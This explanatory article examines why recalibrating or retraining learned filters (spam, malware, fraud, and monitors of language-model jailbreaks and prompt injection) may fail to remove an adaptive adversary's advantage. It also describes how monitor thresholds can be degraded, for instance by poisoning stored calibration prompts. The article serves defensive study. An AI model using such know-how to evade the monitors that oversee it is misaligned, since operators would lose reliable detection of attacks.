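# When recalibrating or retraining a learned safety filter fails to remove an adversary's advantage

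## How a learned filter works and what an adversary gains against it

A learned filter scores incoming items and blocks those whose score passes a threshold. It learns to score items from examples labelled harmful or harmless. Email providers use such filters against spam, banks against fraudulent payments, and antivirus companies against malicious software (malware). Companies that offer AI chatbots use filters called *monitors* to check a language model's prompts, outputs or internal activity. In each setting, some people whose items get blocked change what they send, and the filter begins to miss attacks it used to catch.

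The operator can then move the threshold, refit the rule on newer examples, or change what the filter measures. Moving the threshold is the quickest, and changing what the filter measures usually takes the longest. A repair can work only if it changes the part of the filter that the adversary has exploited, so this section describes those parts first.

### From an email to a decision

Naive Bayes, the standard spam filter of the early 2000s, is simple enough to work through by hand. It reduces the text of an email to *features*, the measurements that the decision rule uses. The simplest version has one yes-or-no feature for each word in the vocabulary, recording whether the word occurs in the email. This discards word order, layout and repetition. Two emails that contain the same set of words have the same features, so they always get the same score, however different they look to a reader.

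The score here is an estimate of the odds that the email is spam. Suppose that one email in six is spam, so the odds start at 1 to 5. An email contains the words "refinance" and "click". In the training examples, "refinance" was 40 times as common in spam as in legitimate mail, and "click" was 10 times as common (invented figures). The filter multiplies 1/5 × 40 × 10 to get odds of 80 to 1. A full calculation would also count absent words. The method is called "naive" because multiplying the ratios treats each word as independent of the others.

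A threshold turns the score into a decision, and the right threshold depends on how bad each kind of error is. Suppose a correct decision earns 1 point, a missed spam loses 1 and a blocked legitimate email loses 10. Blocking then earns more points on average whenever the odds of spam exceed (1 + 10)/(1 + 1), or 5.5 to 1. At odds of 80 to 1, the filter blocks the email. If the spammer adds the word "meeting", which in this example is 20 times as common in legitimate mail as in spam, the odds fall to 4 to 1 and the email goes through with its offer unchanged.

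### Error rates and the adversary's advantage

The *true positive rate* is the share of harmful items that the filter blocks. The *false positive rate* is the share of harmless items that it blocks by mistake. Lowering the threshold tends to raise both. Neither rate depends on the proportion of spam in the mail, but overall accuracy does, and that proportion can be very unstable. Fawcett (2003), in *"In vivo" spam filtering*, cited one user's mail, in which the daily share of spam ranged from 32 to 90 per cent over a month.

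Operators commonly set the false positive rate first, because a legitimate email deleted at the server may be important and leaves no trace, while a missed spam is only a slight irritation. Fawcett reported that the technology chief at BrightMail, a filtering company, thought blocking even a little legitimate mail defeats the purpose of a filter, because users must then search their spam folders for it. The exact limit is often arbitrary. The organisers of a 2003 data-mining competition allowed at most 1 per cent false positives and gave no reason for the figure.

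The *adversary's advantage* is the extra share of harmful items that gets through, at a fixed false positive rate, because the adversary has adapted to the filter:

advantage = true positive rate before adaptation − true positive rate after adaptation

The definition needs a fixed false positive rate because an operator can nearly always recover some true positives by lowering the threshold and blocking more legitimate items. Without the fixed rate, this trade would count as a repair.

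Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004) ran an experiment in *Adversarial Classification* that shows the advantage directly. They took 2,412 legitimate messages and 481 spam messages from a linguistics mailing list and trained a naive Bayes filter with the same costs as in the example above. It blocked 387 of the spam messages (a true positive rate of 80.5 per cent) and 2 legitimate ones. Then they simulated a spammer who knew the filter's rule exactly and could add up to 20 words to each message. All 481 spam messages got through. The filter and the legitimate mail had not changed, so the false positives stayed at 2, and the advantage was 80.5 percentage points, the filter's entire true positive rate. A spammer who could only swap words for synonyms got 408 messages through, for an advantage of 65 points.

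Adapting also costs the adversary something. In the experiment each message that got through was worth 20 units to the spammer and each added word cost 1, which is where the limit of 20 words comes from. Beyond that point the disguise would cost more than it earned. Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, wrote such a cost as a weighted sum over features:

a(x) = Σᵢ aᵢ |xᵢ − xᵢᵃ|

Here xᵃ is the item the adversary ideally wants to send, x is the altered version, and aᵢ is the cost of changing feature i by one unit. The advantage does not include this cost. Two filters can miss the same share of spam even if one forces the spammer to add twenty words and the other only one. A repair that leaves the advantage unchanged may therefore still raise the cost enough to deter some adversaries.

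### Filtering as a game

*Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017), a history of attacks on machine learning, traces the field to the work of Dalvi and colleagues. It rejects the more popular starting date of 2014, when researchers showed that imperceptible changes to a picture could fool deep image-recognition networks. Dalvi and colleagues modeled filtering as a game between a classifier and an adversary, each with its own costs and payoffs. Solving the general game took too much computation, so they studied a sequence of moves.

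The adversary moves by finding, for each blocked message, the cheapest set of changes that takes it below the threshold. The classifier replies by working backwards. For each incoming message x′ it considers every original message x that the adversary would have turned into x′, and adds up how likely those originals were as spam:

P_A(x′ | spam) = Σ P(x | spam), over all x with A(x) = x′

A(x) is the adversary's best disguise of x, or x itself if the adversary has no reason to alter it. The adversary-aware filter now treats a message as suspect if it looks only just legitimate and a single easy disguise could have produced it from an obvious spam. Against the spammer who added words, this filter missed 93 spam messages and blocked no legitimate ones, so the spammer's advantage was gone. Against the spammer who used synonyms, it missed 164 and blocked one legitimate message.

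The new filter used the same kind of word features as the old one and differed only in its decision rule, so an adversary's complete success against one rule does not show that the features are worthless. But the result depends on strong assumptions. Lowd and Meek called it unrealistic to suppose that the adversary knows the filter perfectly. Barreno (2008) pointed out in *Evaluating the Security of Machine Learning Algorithms* that the defence requires the filter to stay one step ahead of an adversary who plays optimally against the old filter. If the spammer changes nothing, the new filter misclassifies some messages that the old one classified correctly.

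Dalvi and colleagues also ran the game for many rounds, and with the word-adding spammer it never settled. The spammer added words that looked innocent, which made them common in spam, so the next filter stopped treating them as innocent. The spammer then dropped those words, and they looked innocent again. The filter's performance alternated between two levels.

### Which repair changes which part

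A filter has three parts that matter when choosing a repair: what it observes, the features it computes from those observations, and the decision rule that turns the features into a score and a verdict. *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues, 2019) formalizes this process with a feature mapping φ, which turns an object z, such as an email or a program, into a list of numbers x = φ(z), and a function h, which scores x. Because h receives only x, the decision rule cannot use any difference between two objects that φ discards.

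| Part of the filter | In the spam example | Repair that changes it |
|---|---|---|
| What it observes | The text of the email | A new data source, such as the sending server's past record |
| Features | Which words occur | New features computed from the same data |
| Decision rule | The weight of each word, and the threshold | Recalibration, or retraining with fixed features |

*Recalibration* means changing the threshold, or the mapping from scores to probabilities, without changing how the filter ranks items. In the example, lowering the threshold from 5.5 to 3 would catch the email with "meeting" in it, along with every legitimate email that scores between 3 and 5.5. *Retraining* means fitting the decision rule again on newer labelled data, with the same inputs. If the newer spam often contains "meeting", the word loses much of its weight as a sign of legitimate mail, and the ranking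 changes.

If the features stay fixed, neither recalibrating nor retraining can separate two emails that contain the same words. When an adversary can give harmful items the same features as harmless ones, every decision rule must treat the two alike. The *feature limit* is the best result any classifier could reach on the same features once the adversary has adapted.

Biggio and Roli recount that spammers exploited this kind of weakness in 2005, when they began putting their message in an attached image. Filters that analysed an email's text then had no message text to weigh, so new word weights could not help. Because the image arrived with the email, filter makers needed no new source of data. They computed new features instead: fingerprints of known spam images, and text extracted from suspect images by character recognition. Spammers then obscured the lettering with random noise patterns,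 and developers turned to filters trained on low-level visual properties of the images.

The parts also differ in how quickly an operator can start using a change. A team that has stored the raw emails can compute a new feature for last year's mail and train on it immediately. If nobody recorded a measurement at the time, the team usually can't recover it, and may have to wait for labelled examples to accumulate before it can train a filter on a new data source.

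### When the network computes its own features

Features are clearly separate from the decision rule when engineers choose them by hand, but less so in a neural network trained end to end, where a single training process fits everything between the raw input and the score. Pierazzi and colleagues allow for this with a definition of feature mapping that includes features the model computes internally. Retraining an end-to-end network changes its features as well as its decision rule. For example, training on new spam can make a network sensitive to stray punctuation inside words, which it previously ignored, without an engineer designing a feature to detect it.

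Two limits remain however often the operator retrains. First, the network cannot use information that is missing from its input. If a payment record holds only the amount, the shop and the time, a purchase by the cardholder and one by a thief can produce the same record, and no amount of training will enable the network to distinguish them. Second, the network can do only a limited amount of computation. If an email carries malware in an encrypted archive and gives the password in its text, the input contains everything needed to identify the malware, but a filter that cannot decrypt the archive cannot use that information. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, noted in its guide to attacks on machine learning that theorists have begun to prove limits on widely used defences.

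Some neural network filters keep a large pretrained network frozen and train only a small classifier on its output. Retraining the classifier does not change the features, so the choice of repair is the same as for naive Bayes. A report that a team has "retrained" its filter is therefore hard to judge without knowing which parts the training could change.

### Drift, evasion and poisoning

A filter can also lose accuracy when nobody is trying to defeat it. *Drift* is any change over time in the items a filter receives, whether or not anyone intends it. It can be abrupt, gradual or recurring, according to *Concept Drift Detection and Adaptive Retraining of Malware Classification Models* (2026). Fawcett's spam data contained several kinds. The word "christmas" surged late in the year. Words from a scam about Nigerian bank accounts came and went with the scam. In April 2003, ads for "Iraq's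 Most Wanted" playing cards filled inboxes. The ads soon faded, and few of their distinctive terms predicted anything afterward.

Fawcett distinguished these changes from those caused by the contest between spammers and filters. Spammers wrote "v.ia.g.ra", or put invisible formatting codes in the middle of words, because filters had started to look for the plain versions. Researchers in computer security often use "concept drift" for both kinds of change, as does *ADAPT* (2025), a paper on malware detection. The cause matters when choosing a repair because, as Dalvi and colleagues explained in 2004, methods built for drift allow for data that changes over time but not for changes that depend on the filter itself.

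Under ordinary drift, a filter retrained on recent data stays useful until the data changes again. When an adversary is trying to evade the filter, the update can itself prompt the next change. An *adaptive adversary* observes the current filter, changes tactics in response, and does so again after each repair. Malware writers often work this way. According to an earlier study cited in *Trident* (2026), they submit drafts to public scanning services, study the results and revise the code until no scanner detects it.

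Dalvi and colleagues' experiments suggest that an adversary can harm a filter far more than ordinary drift does. To imitate drift, they trained filters on the linguistics mailing list and applied them to a quite different collection of 1,431 emails. These filters did only marginally worse than filters trained on the second collection itself. An adversary who added twenty well-chosen words to each message had reduced the true positive rate to zero. One test of this kind cannot show that ordinary drift is always mild, and the adversary had perfect information, but the difference is a reason not to infer the size of one problem from the other. A spammer cannot rewrite other people's legitimate mail, so if the harmless items have also changed, evasion is at most part of the explanation.

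Evasion alters the items that a filter receives after deployment, while *poisoning* corrupts the training data so that the filter itself is faulty. NIST makes the same distinction between attacks at deployment and attacks in training. Barreno tested poisoning on SpamBayes, a popular spam filter of the time. An attacker who controlled 1 per cent of the training messages could fill them with ordinary words and make the filter treat so much legitimate mail as suspect that it became unusable. Poisoning can work even when every label is correct. Yang, Lie and Papernot (2026), in *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection*, studied an attacker who uploads doctored but harmless programs to the public platforms from which defenders collect training samples. A classifier retrained on these samples can learn to pass malware that carries the same doctored pattern.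 Frequent retraining on fresh data gives such an attacker more opportunities, and the remedies are to vet the data and to use training methods that tolerate some contamination. Whether retraining can remove an evader's advantage is a separate question, and it is clearest when the training data are sound.

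## Moving the threshold and recalibrating the scores

Recalibration is the easiest repair, and an operator can lower a threshold in minutes. But recalibration doesn't change how the filter ranks items, and that ranking determines how many harmful items the filter can block at a given false positive rate.

### The ROC curve

Each threshold gives the filter one true positive rate and one false positive rate. The *receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve* plots these pairs, with the false positive rate on the horizontal axis and the true positive rate on the vertical axis. The curve runs from the bottom left corner, where the threshold is so high that the filter blocks nothing, to the top right, where it is so low that the filter blocks everything. The point on the curve for the threshold in use is called the *operating point*.

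When an adversary disguises harmful items, their scores fall and the filter's ROC curve drops. The adversary's advantage is the vertical distance between the old curve and the new one at the operator's chosen false positive rate.

The usual summary of the curve is the area under it (AUC), which equals the probability that a randomly chosen harmful item scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one (*Recalibrating binary probabilistic classifiers*, 2025). A perfect ranking has an AUC of 1 and a random one has 0.5.

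### Why recalibration cannot raise the curve

Suppose the operator replaces every score s with g(s), where g is strictly increasing, so that a higher score always stays higher. Then for any item and any threshold t,

s ≥ t exactly when g(s) ≥ g(t).

The threshold g(t) on the new scores blocks the same items as t did on the old ones, so neither error rate changes. This holds for every t, so the two sets of scores trace the same curve.

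The standard recalibration methods are of this kind. *Platt scaling* turns a raw score s into a probability

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(ws + b))

and uses labelled examples to choose w and b. The function is strictly increasing as long as w is positive. *Temperature scaling* divides a neural network's raw score by a single positive number T. With two classes it is Platt scaling with w = 1/T and b = 0, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) points out. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) found that this simple method was often the most effective cure for misstated probabilities. A T above 1 pulls probabilities towards 50 per cent but never carries one across, so a filter that blocks everything above 50 per cent makes the same decisions before and after.

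Isotonic regression, another common method, fits a non-decreasing step function to the scores. Items on the same step are tied, which can change the AUC slightly. But Charpentier and Fernandes Machado (2026) proved in *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores* that every threshold on the new scores still blocks the same items as some threshold on the old ones, so the operator gains no new options.

Charpentier and Fernandes Machado also split a filter's error into parts that match the possible repairs. For the average squared error of a stated probability S, the split is

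E[(S − Y)²] = E[(S − C)²] + E[(C − Q)²] + E[Q(1 − Q)]

Y is 1 for a harmful item and 0 for a harmless one. C is the true share of harmful items among those with the same score, and Q is the true share among those with the same features. Recalibration can reduce only E[(S − C)²], the mean squared gap between the stated probability S and the true share C. E[(C − Q)²] is the loss from giving the same score to items whose features indicate different risks, and a better decision rule can reduce it. Reducing E[Q(1 − Q)] requires better features.

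Good calibration is no evidence of good detection. If one item in 10,000 is harmful, a filter that gives every item a probability of 0.01 per cent is perfectly calibrated, even though it cannot distinguish harmful items from harmless ones.

### What a lower threshold costs

Suppose a filter receives 10 million harmless and 1,000 harmful items a day, with these (invented) results at three thresholds:

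| False positive rate | Harmless items blocked per day | Harmful items blocked, before the adversary adapts | Harmful items blocked, after the adversary adapts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 10,000 | 900 | 500 |
| 1% | 100,000 | 960 | 700 |
| 5% | 500,000 | 990 | 900 |

At a false positive rate of 0.1 per cent, the filter catches 900 harmful items a day and blocks about 11 harmless items for each one. After the adversary adapts, the filter catches 500. Lowering the threshold until the false positive rate reaches 1 per cent catches 200 more harmful items a day but blocks another 90,000 harmless ones, or 450 for each extra harmful item. Catching the next 200 means blocking another 2,000 harmless items for each one. The filter then catches 900 harmful items a day again, but it blocks half a million harmless ones. At the original false positive rate, the adversary's advantage is still 40 percentage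 points.

The price of each extra detection is

(harmless items ÷ harmful items) × (rise in false positive rate ÷ rise in true positive rate)

The first factor is 10,000 in this example, so even a small rise in the false positive rate blocks many more harmless items for each harmful one caught. Where harmful items are more common, the same filter blocks far fewer harmless items for each harmful one it catches. Berlin (2026), in *Full-range Binary Classifier Calibration for Stable Model Updates in Production*, tested a fraud filter on card payments, of which about one in 580 was fraudulent. It caught 83 per cent of the fraud at a false positive rate of 0.1 per cent, so it blocked fewer legitimate payments than fraudulent ones. With 10,000 harmless items for each harmful one, a filter with the same two rates would block about 12 harmless items for each harmful one it caught.

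The second factor depends on where the adversary's items sit. If they lie just under the threshold, lowering it slightly catches nearly all of them. In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) tested detectors that look for jailbreaks in a language model's internal activity. One detector caught 11 per cent of the prompts in one family of jailbreaks at a false positive rate of 5.4 per cent, and all of them at 7.6 per cent. With the traffic in the example, lowering the threshold over even this steep stretch of the curve would flag about 250 more harmless prompts for each additional jailbreak caught.

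### When the threshold is what has gone wrong

A filter can start missing attacks even though its ROC curve has barely changed. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, trained simple classifiers on the internal activity of language models, fixed their thresholds, and then replaced each language model with an updated version. After one update, the share of harmful prompts caught fell from 74 to 37 per cent, although the test prompts were the same and the AUC slipped only from 0.978 to 0.973. The update had lowered the scores of harmless and harmful prompts together, which left the old threshold too high and also cut the false positive rate to about a twentieth of its former value. An operator who saw only the fall in the share caught might suspect a new attack.

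Another update had the opposite effect, raising the false positive rate from 1 to 15 per cent and the detection rate from 40 to 79 per cent. Shire and Kim rescored 1,000 stored harmless prompts with the new model and reset the threshold to block 1 per cent of them. The false positive rate returned to its target and detection fell to 35 per cent, so the extra detections had come entirely from accepting more false positives.

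Tehabsim and colleagues found the same pattern when they moved from curated test prompts to prompts from real chatbot users. They set one detector's threshold to block 5 per cent of the curated harmless prompts, but it blocked 12 to 27 per cent of real users' prompts, depending on the language model. Resetting the threshold on real traffic brought the rate close to 5 per cent, but average detection on one model fell from 97 to 57 per cent. The 97 per cent figure had therefore overstated how well the detector could perform on that model while blocking only 5 per cent of real users' prompts.

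This kind of reset requires only harmless items, but usually many of them. Berlin, who works on AI security at Cisco, recommends a reset after every retraining, because a given score rarely means the same thing once the filter has been retrained. An operator needs roughly 4/(r²p) harmless items to estimate a false positive rate p to within a relative error r. For a rate of 0.1 per cent and a relative error of 25 per cent, that is 64,000 items.

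The adversary must also be unable to tamper with the stored items. With 1,000 items and a target of flagging 1 per cent of them, the threshold is near the tenth-highest score. When Shire and Kim added ten high-scoring harmful prompts to the store, the reset threshold rose above the score of every harmless prompt, and the filter caught less than 2 per cent of attacks.

The miss rate alone can point to the wrong repair. In *Confidently Wrong*, Biswas (2026) tested detectors of *prompt injection*, in which someone hides instructions to a language model inside a document. Biswas set each detector's threshold for 1 per cent false positives on ordinary prompts, then applied it to emails and tables with hidden instructions. A language model acting as judge missed 81 per cent of the attacks, and ProtectAI-v2, a smaller purpose-built classifier, missed 69 per cent. But the judge had an AUC of 0.91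 and blocked only 0.1 per cent of harmless documents, so its threshold could be lowered to catch more attacks. ProtectAI-v2 had an AUC of 0.42 and blocked 40 per cent of harmless documents but only 31 per cent of attacks, so no threshold could make it useful on this material.

### Correcting for a changed base rate

Recalibration is also the right repair when harmful items have become more or less common but look the same as before. Statisticians call this *label shift*. The ROC curve stays put, since neither error rate depends on the proportion, but the filter's probabilities are wrong because they assume the old one. Bayes' theorem gives the correction, which *Shift Happens* (2021) sets out for probabilities. It is simplest in odds:

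new odds = old odds × (new base odds ÷ old base odds)

The base odds are the number of harmful items for each harmless one. In the earlier spam example, the base odds were 1 to 5, and the disguised email got through because its odds of 4 to 1 were below the threshold of 5.5 to 1. If half of all mail becomes spam, the base odds are 1 to 1 and every email's odds rise fivefold. The disguised email's odds reach 20 to 1, and the filter blocks it. The filter also blocks every legitimate email whose odds used to be above 1.1 to 1. Blocking more legitimate email to catch more spam is now worthwhile because a borderline email is more likely to be spam. The ranking of emails has not changed, so the spammer keeps the same advantage at a fixed false positive rate.

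Often nobody knows the new proportion. A method by Saerens and colleagues estimates it from unlabelled items. It starts from a guess, corrects every probability to fit that guess, takes the average of the corrected probabilities as the next guess, and repeats until the figure settles. Alexandari, Kundaje and Shrikumar (2019) note in *Maximum Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration is Hard-To-Beat at Label Shift Adaptation* that the method needs no retraining but assumes well-calibrated probabilities, which modern neural networks do not give by default. They found that, with suitable calibration first, it matched newer methods that require retraining.

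An adversary who disguises attacks breaks the assumption that harmful items look the same as before. The disguised items score low, so the procedure counts some of them as harmless and underestimates the harmful share. It then lowers every item's estimated probability of being harmful, and more attacks get through.

Accurate probabilities matter most when a later decision uses them. Suppose a bank has a person review a payment whenever the expected loss exceeds the 5-dollar cost of a review. A 200-dollar payment with a 4 per cent chance of fraud has an expected loss of 8 dollars, so it goes to review. If the true chance is 1 per cent, the expected loss is only 2 dollars, less than the review costs. Recalibration corrects such estimates, even though it catches no more fraud at a fixed false positive rate. *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (2024) found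 that language models used as filters tend to be overconfident, and are badly miscalibrated under attack. The paper tested several recalibration methods but warned against choosing a filter on its calibration alone.

### Separate thresholds for different groups

Some operators set a different threshold for each group of items, such as new and established accounts. Like recalibration, this requires no retraining, but it can raise the curve by re-ranking the items. *Calibration for Stratified Classification Models* (2017) uses thresholds that vary with an item's features for this purpose.

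After the adversary has adapted, the filter in the table catches 500 harmful items a day with a single threshold at a false positive rate of 0.1 per cent. Suppose new accounts send 1 million of the harmless items and 900 of the harmful ones, established accounts send the rest, and the filter's curve is the same within each group. The operator could instead block nothing from established accounts and lower the threshold for new ones until the filter blocks 1 per cent of their harmless items. The filter would still block 10,000 harmless items a day, but it would catch 70 per cent of the 900 harmful items from new accounts, or 630.

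The gain comes from information that the original score did not use. Two items with the same score can now get different verdicts because one comes from a new account, so account age is now a feature of the decision rule. If the model had already made full use of account age, separate thresholds would have added nothing. The adversary can respond to this feature like any other. If the attackers buy established accounts and send everything from those, the filter catches nothing, compared with 500 under a single threshold.

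### Telling a lowered curve from a misplaced threshold

To find out which problem a filter has, an operator can label a sample of recent items and set the threshold so that the filter blocks the same share of recent harmless items as it used to. If detection returns to its old level, the threshold was the problem. If detection stays low at every false positive rate the operator could accept, the curve has fallen. The sample has to include items the filter let through, because the new attacks are among them. It also has to be large enough, because with 200 recent attacks, a measured detection rate of 50 per cent is uncertain by about 7 points either way.

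The AUC is a poor substitute for this check because it averages over the whole curve, most of which lies at false positive rates that no operator would tolerate. Tehabsim and colleagues tested jailbreak detectors against attackers who had not adapted to them. The highest average AUC was 0.96, but at a false positive rate of 1 per cent, no detector caught more than 42 per cent of attacks on average.

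Detection can also fall sharply when the AUC drops only slightly. *The Deployment Gap in AI Media Detection* (2026) describes a detector of AI-generated images that missed 1 per cent of fakes before an attack and 36 per cent during it, while its AUC fell from 0.997 to 0.938. Strictly increasing changes to the scores leave the AUC unchanged, so the attack must have changed how the detector ranked the images, and recalibration cannot restore the original ranking.

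## Retraining on new attacks

Retraining can restore a ranking that an adversary has spoiled, because it refits the decision rule to examples that include the new attacks. In experiments, the ranking often recovers almost completely. How well these results predict a live filter's recovery depends on which items the experimenters used for testing and whether their adversary could respond to the retrained filter.

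### Collecting, labelling and weighting the examples

The steps are the same whether an operator refits a malware filter every month or a jailbreak detector every week. The operator collects recent items, labels them, decides how much weight to give them relative to older data, refits the decision rule, and tests it on even newer items.

Labelling is usually the most demanding part of retraining. Researchers who study Android malware often take their labels from VirusTotal, a service that runs a file through many antivirus programs. *TESSERACT* (Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues, 2018) counted an app as harmless if no program flagged it and as malware if at least four did, and left out the apps in between. It cites a finding that these verdicts take about a year to settle. Some are later reversed. *LAMDA* (Haque, Hossain and colleagues, 2025) rechecked the malware in a large collection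 of Android apps and found that 5 per cent of the samples from 2017 now counted as harmless. Human analysts can check doubtful cases, but *TESSERACT* quotes an estimate that an average company can label only about 80 items a day.

In *active learning*, experts label only a selected few of the new items. *Trident* describes it as the main remedy for drift in malware detection. Pendlebury and colleagues tested a popular version, which selects the items the filter is least certain about. They used Drebin, a linear filter that examines an app's code and settings without running it. They trained it on apps from 2014 and measured its *F1 score* on apps from 2015 and 2016. The F1 score combines the true positive rate with the share of blocked items that are harmful, and a perfect filter scores 1.

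Without retraining, Drebin's F1 averaged 0.58 over the two years. Labelling 1 per cent of the new apps each month, 709 in all, raised it to 0.71, and labelling all 71,988 raised it to 0.82. At 80 items a day, 709 labels take nine days and 71,988 take about 900, which is longer than the test period. The method never sends the experts an attack disguised so well that the filter confidently scores it as harmless, so an operator also needs some labels from random samples or user reports.

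New attacks are usually far outnumbered by old examples, so they may barely change the decision rule if every example has equal weight. An operator can include each new attack several times in the training set, or train only on recent data, though the filter may then forget an old attack that later returns. Pendlebury and colleagues tried a related adjustment, dropping harmless apps until malware made up 25 per cent of Drebin's training set, up from 10 per cent. The filter then missed 2,815 malicious apps, down from 3,851, but wrongly flagged 2,156 harmless ones, up from 965. Lowering the threshold also catches more malware and flags more harmless apps. Either change can raise F1, so an operator should reset the threshold to the old false positive rate before crediting retraining with a gain.

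### Why the test items must come later

Researchers often test filters by *cross-validation*. They shuffle all their examples, divide them into ten parts, train on nine and test on the tenth, and repeat until they have tested on every part. This overstates how well a malware filter will perform after deployment, because malware comes in families of closely related programs. Shuffling puts members of one family on both sides of the split, so the filter is tested on close relatives of its training examples. After deployment it also faces families that did not exist when the operator trained it.

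Pendlebury and colleagues measured how much difference this makes. Under cross-validation, Drebin had an F1 of 0.91, and MaMaDroid, a filter that models how the functions in an app call one another, had 0.83. When they trained both filters on apps from 2014 and tested them on apps from the next two years, Drebin's score fell to 0.58 and MaMaDroid's to 0.32.

They proposed three rules for a fair test:

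- Every training item must be older than every test item.
- The harmless and harmful items must come from the same period. Otherwise the filter may learn to tell old apps from new ones, for instance by Android functions that did not yet exist when the malware was written.
- The test set must contain a realistic share of harmful items, which they put at about 10 per cent for Android apps. When malware made up 90 per cent of both training and test apps, MaMaDroid's time-ordered F1 rose from 0.32 to 0.96.

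The last rule matters because F1, unlike the true and false positive rates, depends on the proportion of malware.

Testing in time order can also change which filter looks best. In the 2018 study, Drebin and a neural network using the same features performed about equally in cross-validation, but the network scored higher on later apps (0.64 against 0.58). Kan, McFadden and colleagues (2024), in *TESSERACT*, an extended version of that study, followed 259,230 apps over five years and found that Drebin scored higher on later apps (0.47 against 0.36), so an advantage in one period may not last into the next. They also found less pronounced drift in Windows programs and PDF files, so the Android figures may not apply to other filters.

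Even a time-ordered test can overstate the benefit of retraining. An experimenter may retrain a filter on January's apps and test it on February's, using January labels that did not settle until the following year. *Detecting Concept Drift in Evolving Malware Families Using Rule-Based Classifier Representations* (2026) notes that true labels for malware typically arrive after a significant delay. The test also relies on archived malware, whose writers were trying to evade the detectors of their day and had no chance to study the filter under test. It therefore shows how well retraining copes with drift, but an adversary who targets the filter itself could do more damage.

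### Retraining spam filters after a targeted attack

In *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters* (2005), Lowd and Meek attacked two spam filters and then retrained them. They built a naive Bayes filter and a *maximum entropy* filter from 500,000 messages that volunteer Hotmail users had labelled before May 2004. Both filters add up a weight for each word, but maximum entropy training sets the weights to predict the labels as well as possible. Each filter had almost 290,000 features. The test set was 10,000 messages that other users received in the first week of May. Lowd and Meek compared the filters at a false positive rate of 10 per cent, which is high partly because users mislabel some of their mail.

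The simulated spammer could send test messages and see which ones the filter blocked. To find useful words, the spammer started with one legitimate message and one spam, then changed the legitimate message one word at a time until the filter blocked it. This gave two messages that differed by one word and fell on opposite sides of the filter's threshold. The spammer then tried adding each word in a dictionary to the barely blocked message, and counted any word that got it through as a "good word".

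This simple search took about 3,000 test messages against naive Bayes and 4,000 against maximum entropy. Using the words it found, the spammer needed to add 59 words to get half of the blocked spam past naive Bayes and 20 to get half past maximum entropy. A longer search, which also ranked the good words by strength, took more than 60,000 test messages but cut these numbers to 29 and 9. The maximum entropy filter made fewer errors on ordinary mail, but it treated many words as very strong signs of legitimate mail, which appears to have made it easier to fool.

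Lowd and Meek split the test week at random into two halves of 5,000 messages. They disguised the spam in one half by adding random words from a list of 1,000 good words until each message got through or had 100 added words. They added this half to the training data, with up to 100 copies of each message to give it enough weight, and refitted the filters. Then they disguised the spam in the other half with the same word lists and tested the filters on it.

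| Filter | Search for good words | Loss of blocked spam before retraining | Loss after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes | Simple | 62.5% | None |
| Naive Bayes | Ranked | 87.2% | None |
| Maximum entropy | Simple | 99.8% | None |
| Maximum entropy | Ranked | 99.9% | 0.15% |

In the three cases marked "None", the retrained filter blocked slightly more of the disguised spam than the original filter had blocked of the undisguised spam. Retraining almost eliminated the adversary's advantage, and neither filter needed a new feature. It also did not make the filters worse at catching ordinary spam.

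But the spammer in this experiment never responded to the retrained filter. The disguises in the test half came from the same word lists as those in the training half, and the mail came from the same week. Lowd and Meek also chose the number of copies that worked best on the test data. The result shows that a filter can unlearn a known list of words. A real spammer could run the search again on the new filter, and the dictionary held 23,000 words that the filters used. The experiment did not measure how many good words a second search would find. Lowd and Meek acknowledged that success depends on who reacts faster, and wrote that they "assume (and hope!)" that operators can retrain a filter before spammers find new words.

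### Retraining against a simulated adversary

An operator can let a simulated adversary respond to each new filter before deploying it. Li, Vorobeychik and Chen (2016), in *A General Retraining Framework for Scalable Adversarial Classification*, turned this idea into an algorithm that works with any learning method:

1. Train the filter on the original data.
2. For each harmful item in the original data, find the simulated adversary's best disguise against the current filter.
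3. Add every disguise that is not already in the training data, with the label "harmful".
4. If step 3 added anything, refit the filter and return to step 2. Otherwise stop.

In their main version, the adversary looks for the altered item x that minimises

f(x) + c(x, xᵢ)

where f(x) is the filter's score and c(x, xᵢ) is the cost of turning the original item xᵢ into x. If the best x would still be blocked, the adversary sends the original.

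The algorithm keeps every earlier attack in the training data. In the repeated game that Dalvi and colleagues ran, by contrast, the spammer could return to an earlier tactic because the filter had stopped guarding against it. If the features allow only finitely many different items, the algorithm must eventually run out of new attacks and stop. In the experiments, it stopped after 5 to 20 rounds.

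When it stops, Li and colleagues can guarantee that

loss against the simulated adversary ≤ loss on the final training set

The loss is a total penalty for wrong or doubtful verdicts. The left side adds up the loss on the original harmless items and the adversary's best disguises against the final filter. The algorithm stops only when all of these are already in the training set. The right side includes them too, along with the original harmful items and all the earlier disguises. Since no item has a negative loss, the right side can't be smaller.

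The loss can still be high despite this guarantee. If a spammer can give every spam message exactly the features of some legitimate one, no decision rule can separate the two, however many disguised messages the training data includes. The algorithm still stops, but with a high loss. An operator therefore has to check the final loss, and the false positives in particular, before concluding that retraining has worked.

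The guarantee also requires the simulated adversary to find the best disguise every time. For many filters that problem is too hard to solve exactly, so a real attacker may find a disguise that the simulation missed. Li and colleagues search by changing one feature at a time from many random starting points, and prove a weaker bound that allows for occasional failures. The guarantee no longer holds if the operator removes or reweights the added attacks to restore the original balance of harmful and harmless items, as an operator naturally might when the added attacks start to outnumber the other items. It covers only the training items and the kinds of change simulated, so other kinds of attack may still succeed.

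In tests on email from the energy company Enron, the method nearly matched an exact algorithm that minimises the loss against the adversary directly but cannot handle more than about 30 features. With 2,000 word features, the retrained filters stayed accurate almost regardless of how easily the simulated adversary could alter a message. In a separate test on handwritten digits, retrained classifiers did about as well as ordinary ones on unaltered images. Retraining still helped when the adversary in the test differed from the one in training in how easily it could make changes.

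Li and colleagues also used data from an experiment in which people rewrote ten spam and phishing emails to get them past a filter. The human attackers were much less effective than the simulated ones. A filter retrained on a model of the human attackers' behaviour caught more of their actual emails, but ten original emails are too few to show how far this result generalises.

### Updating the features as well as the weights

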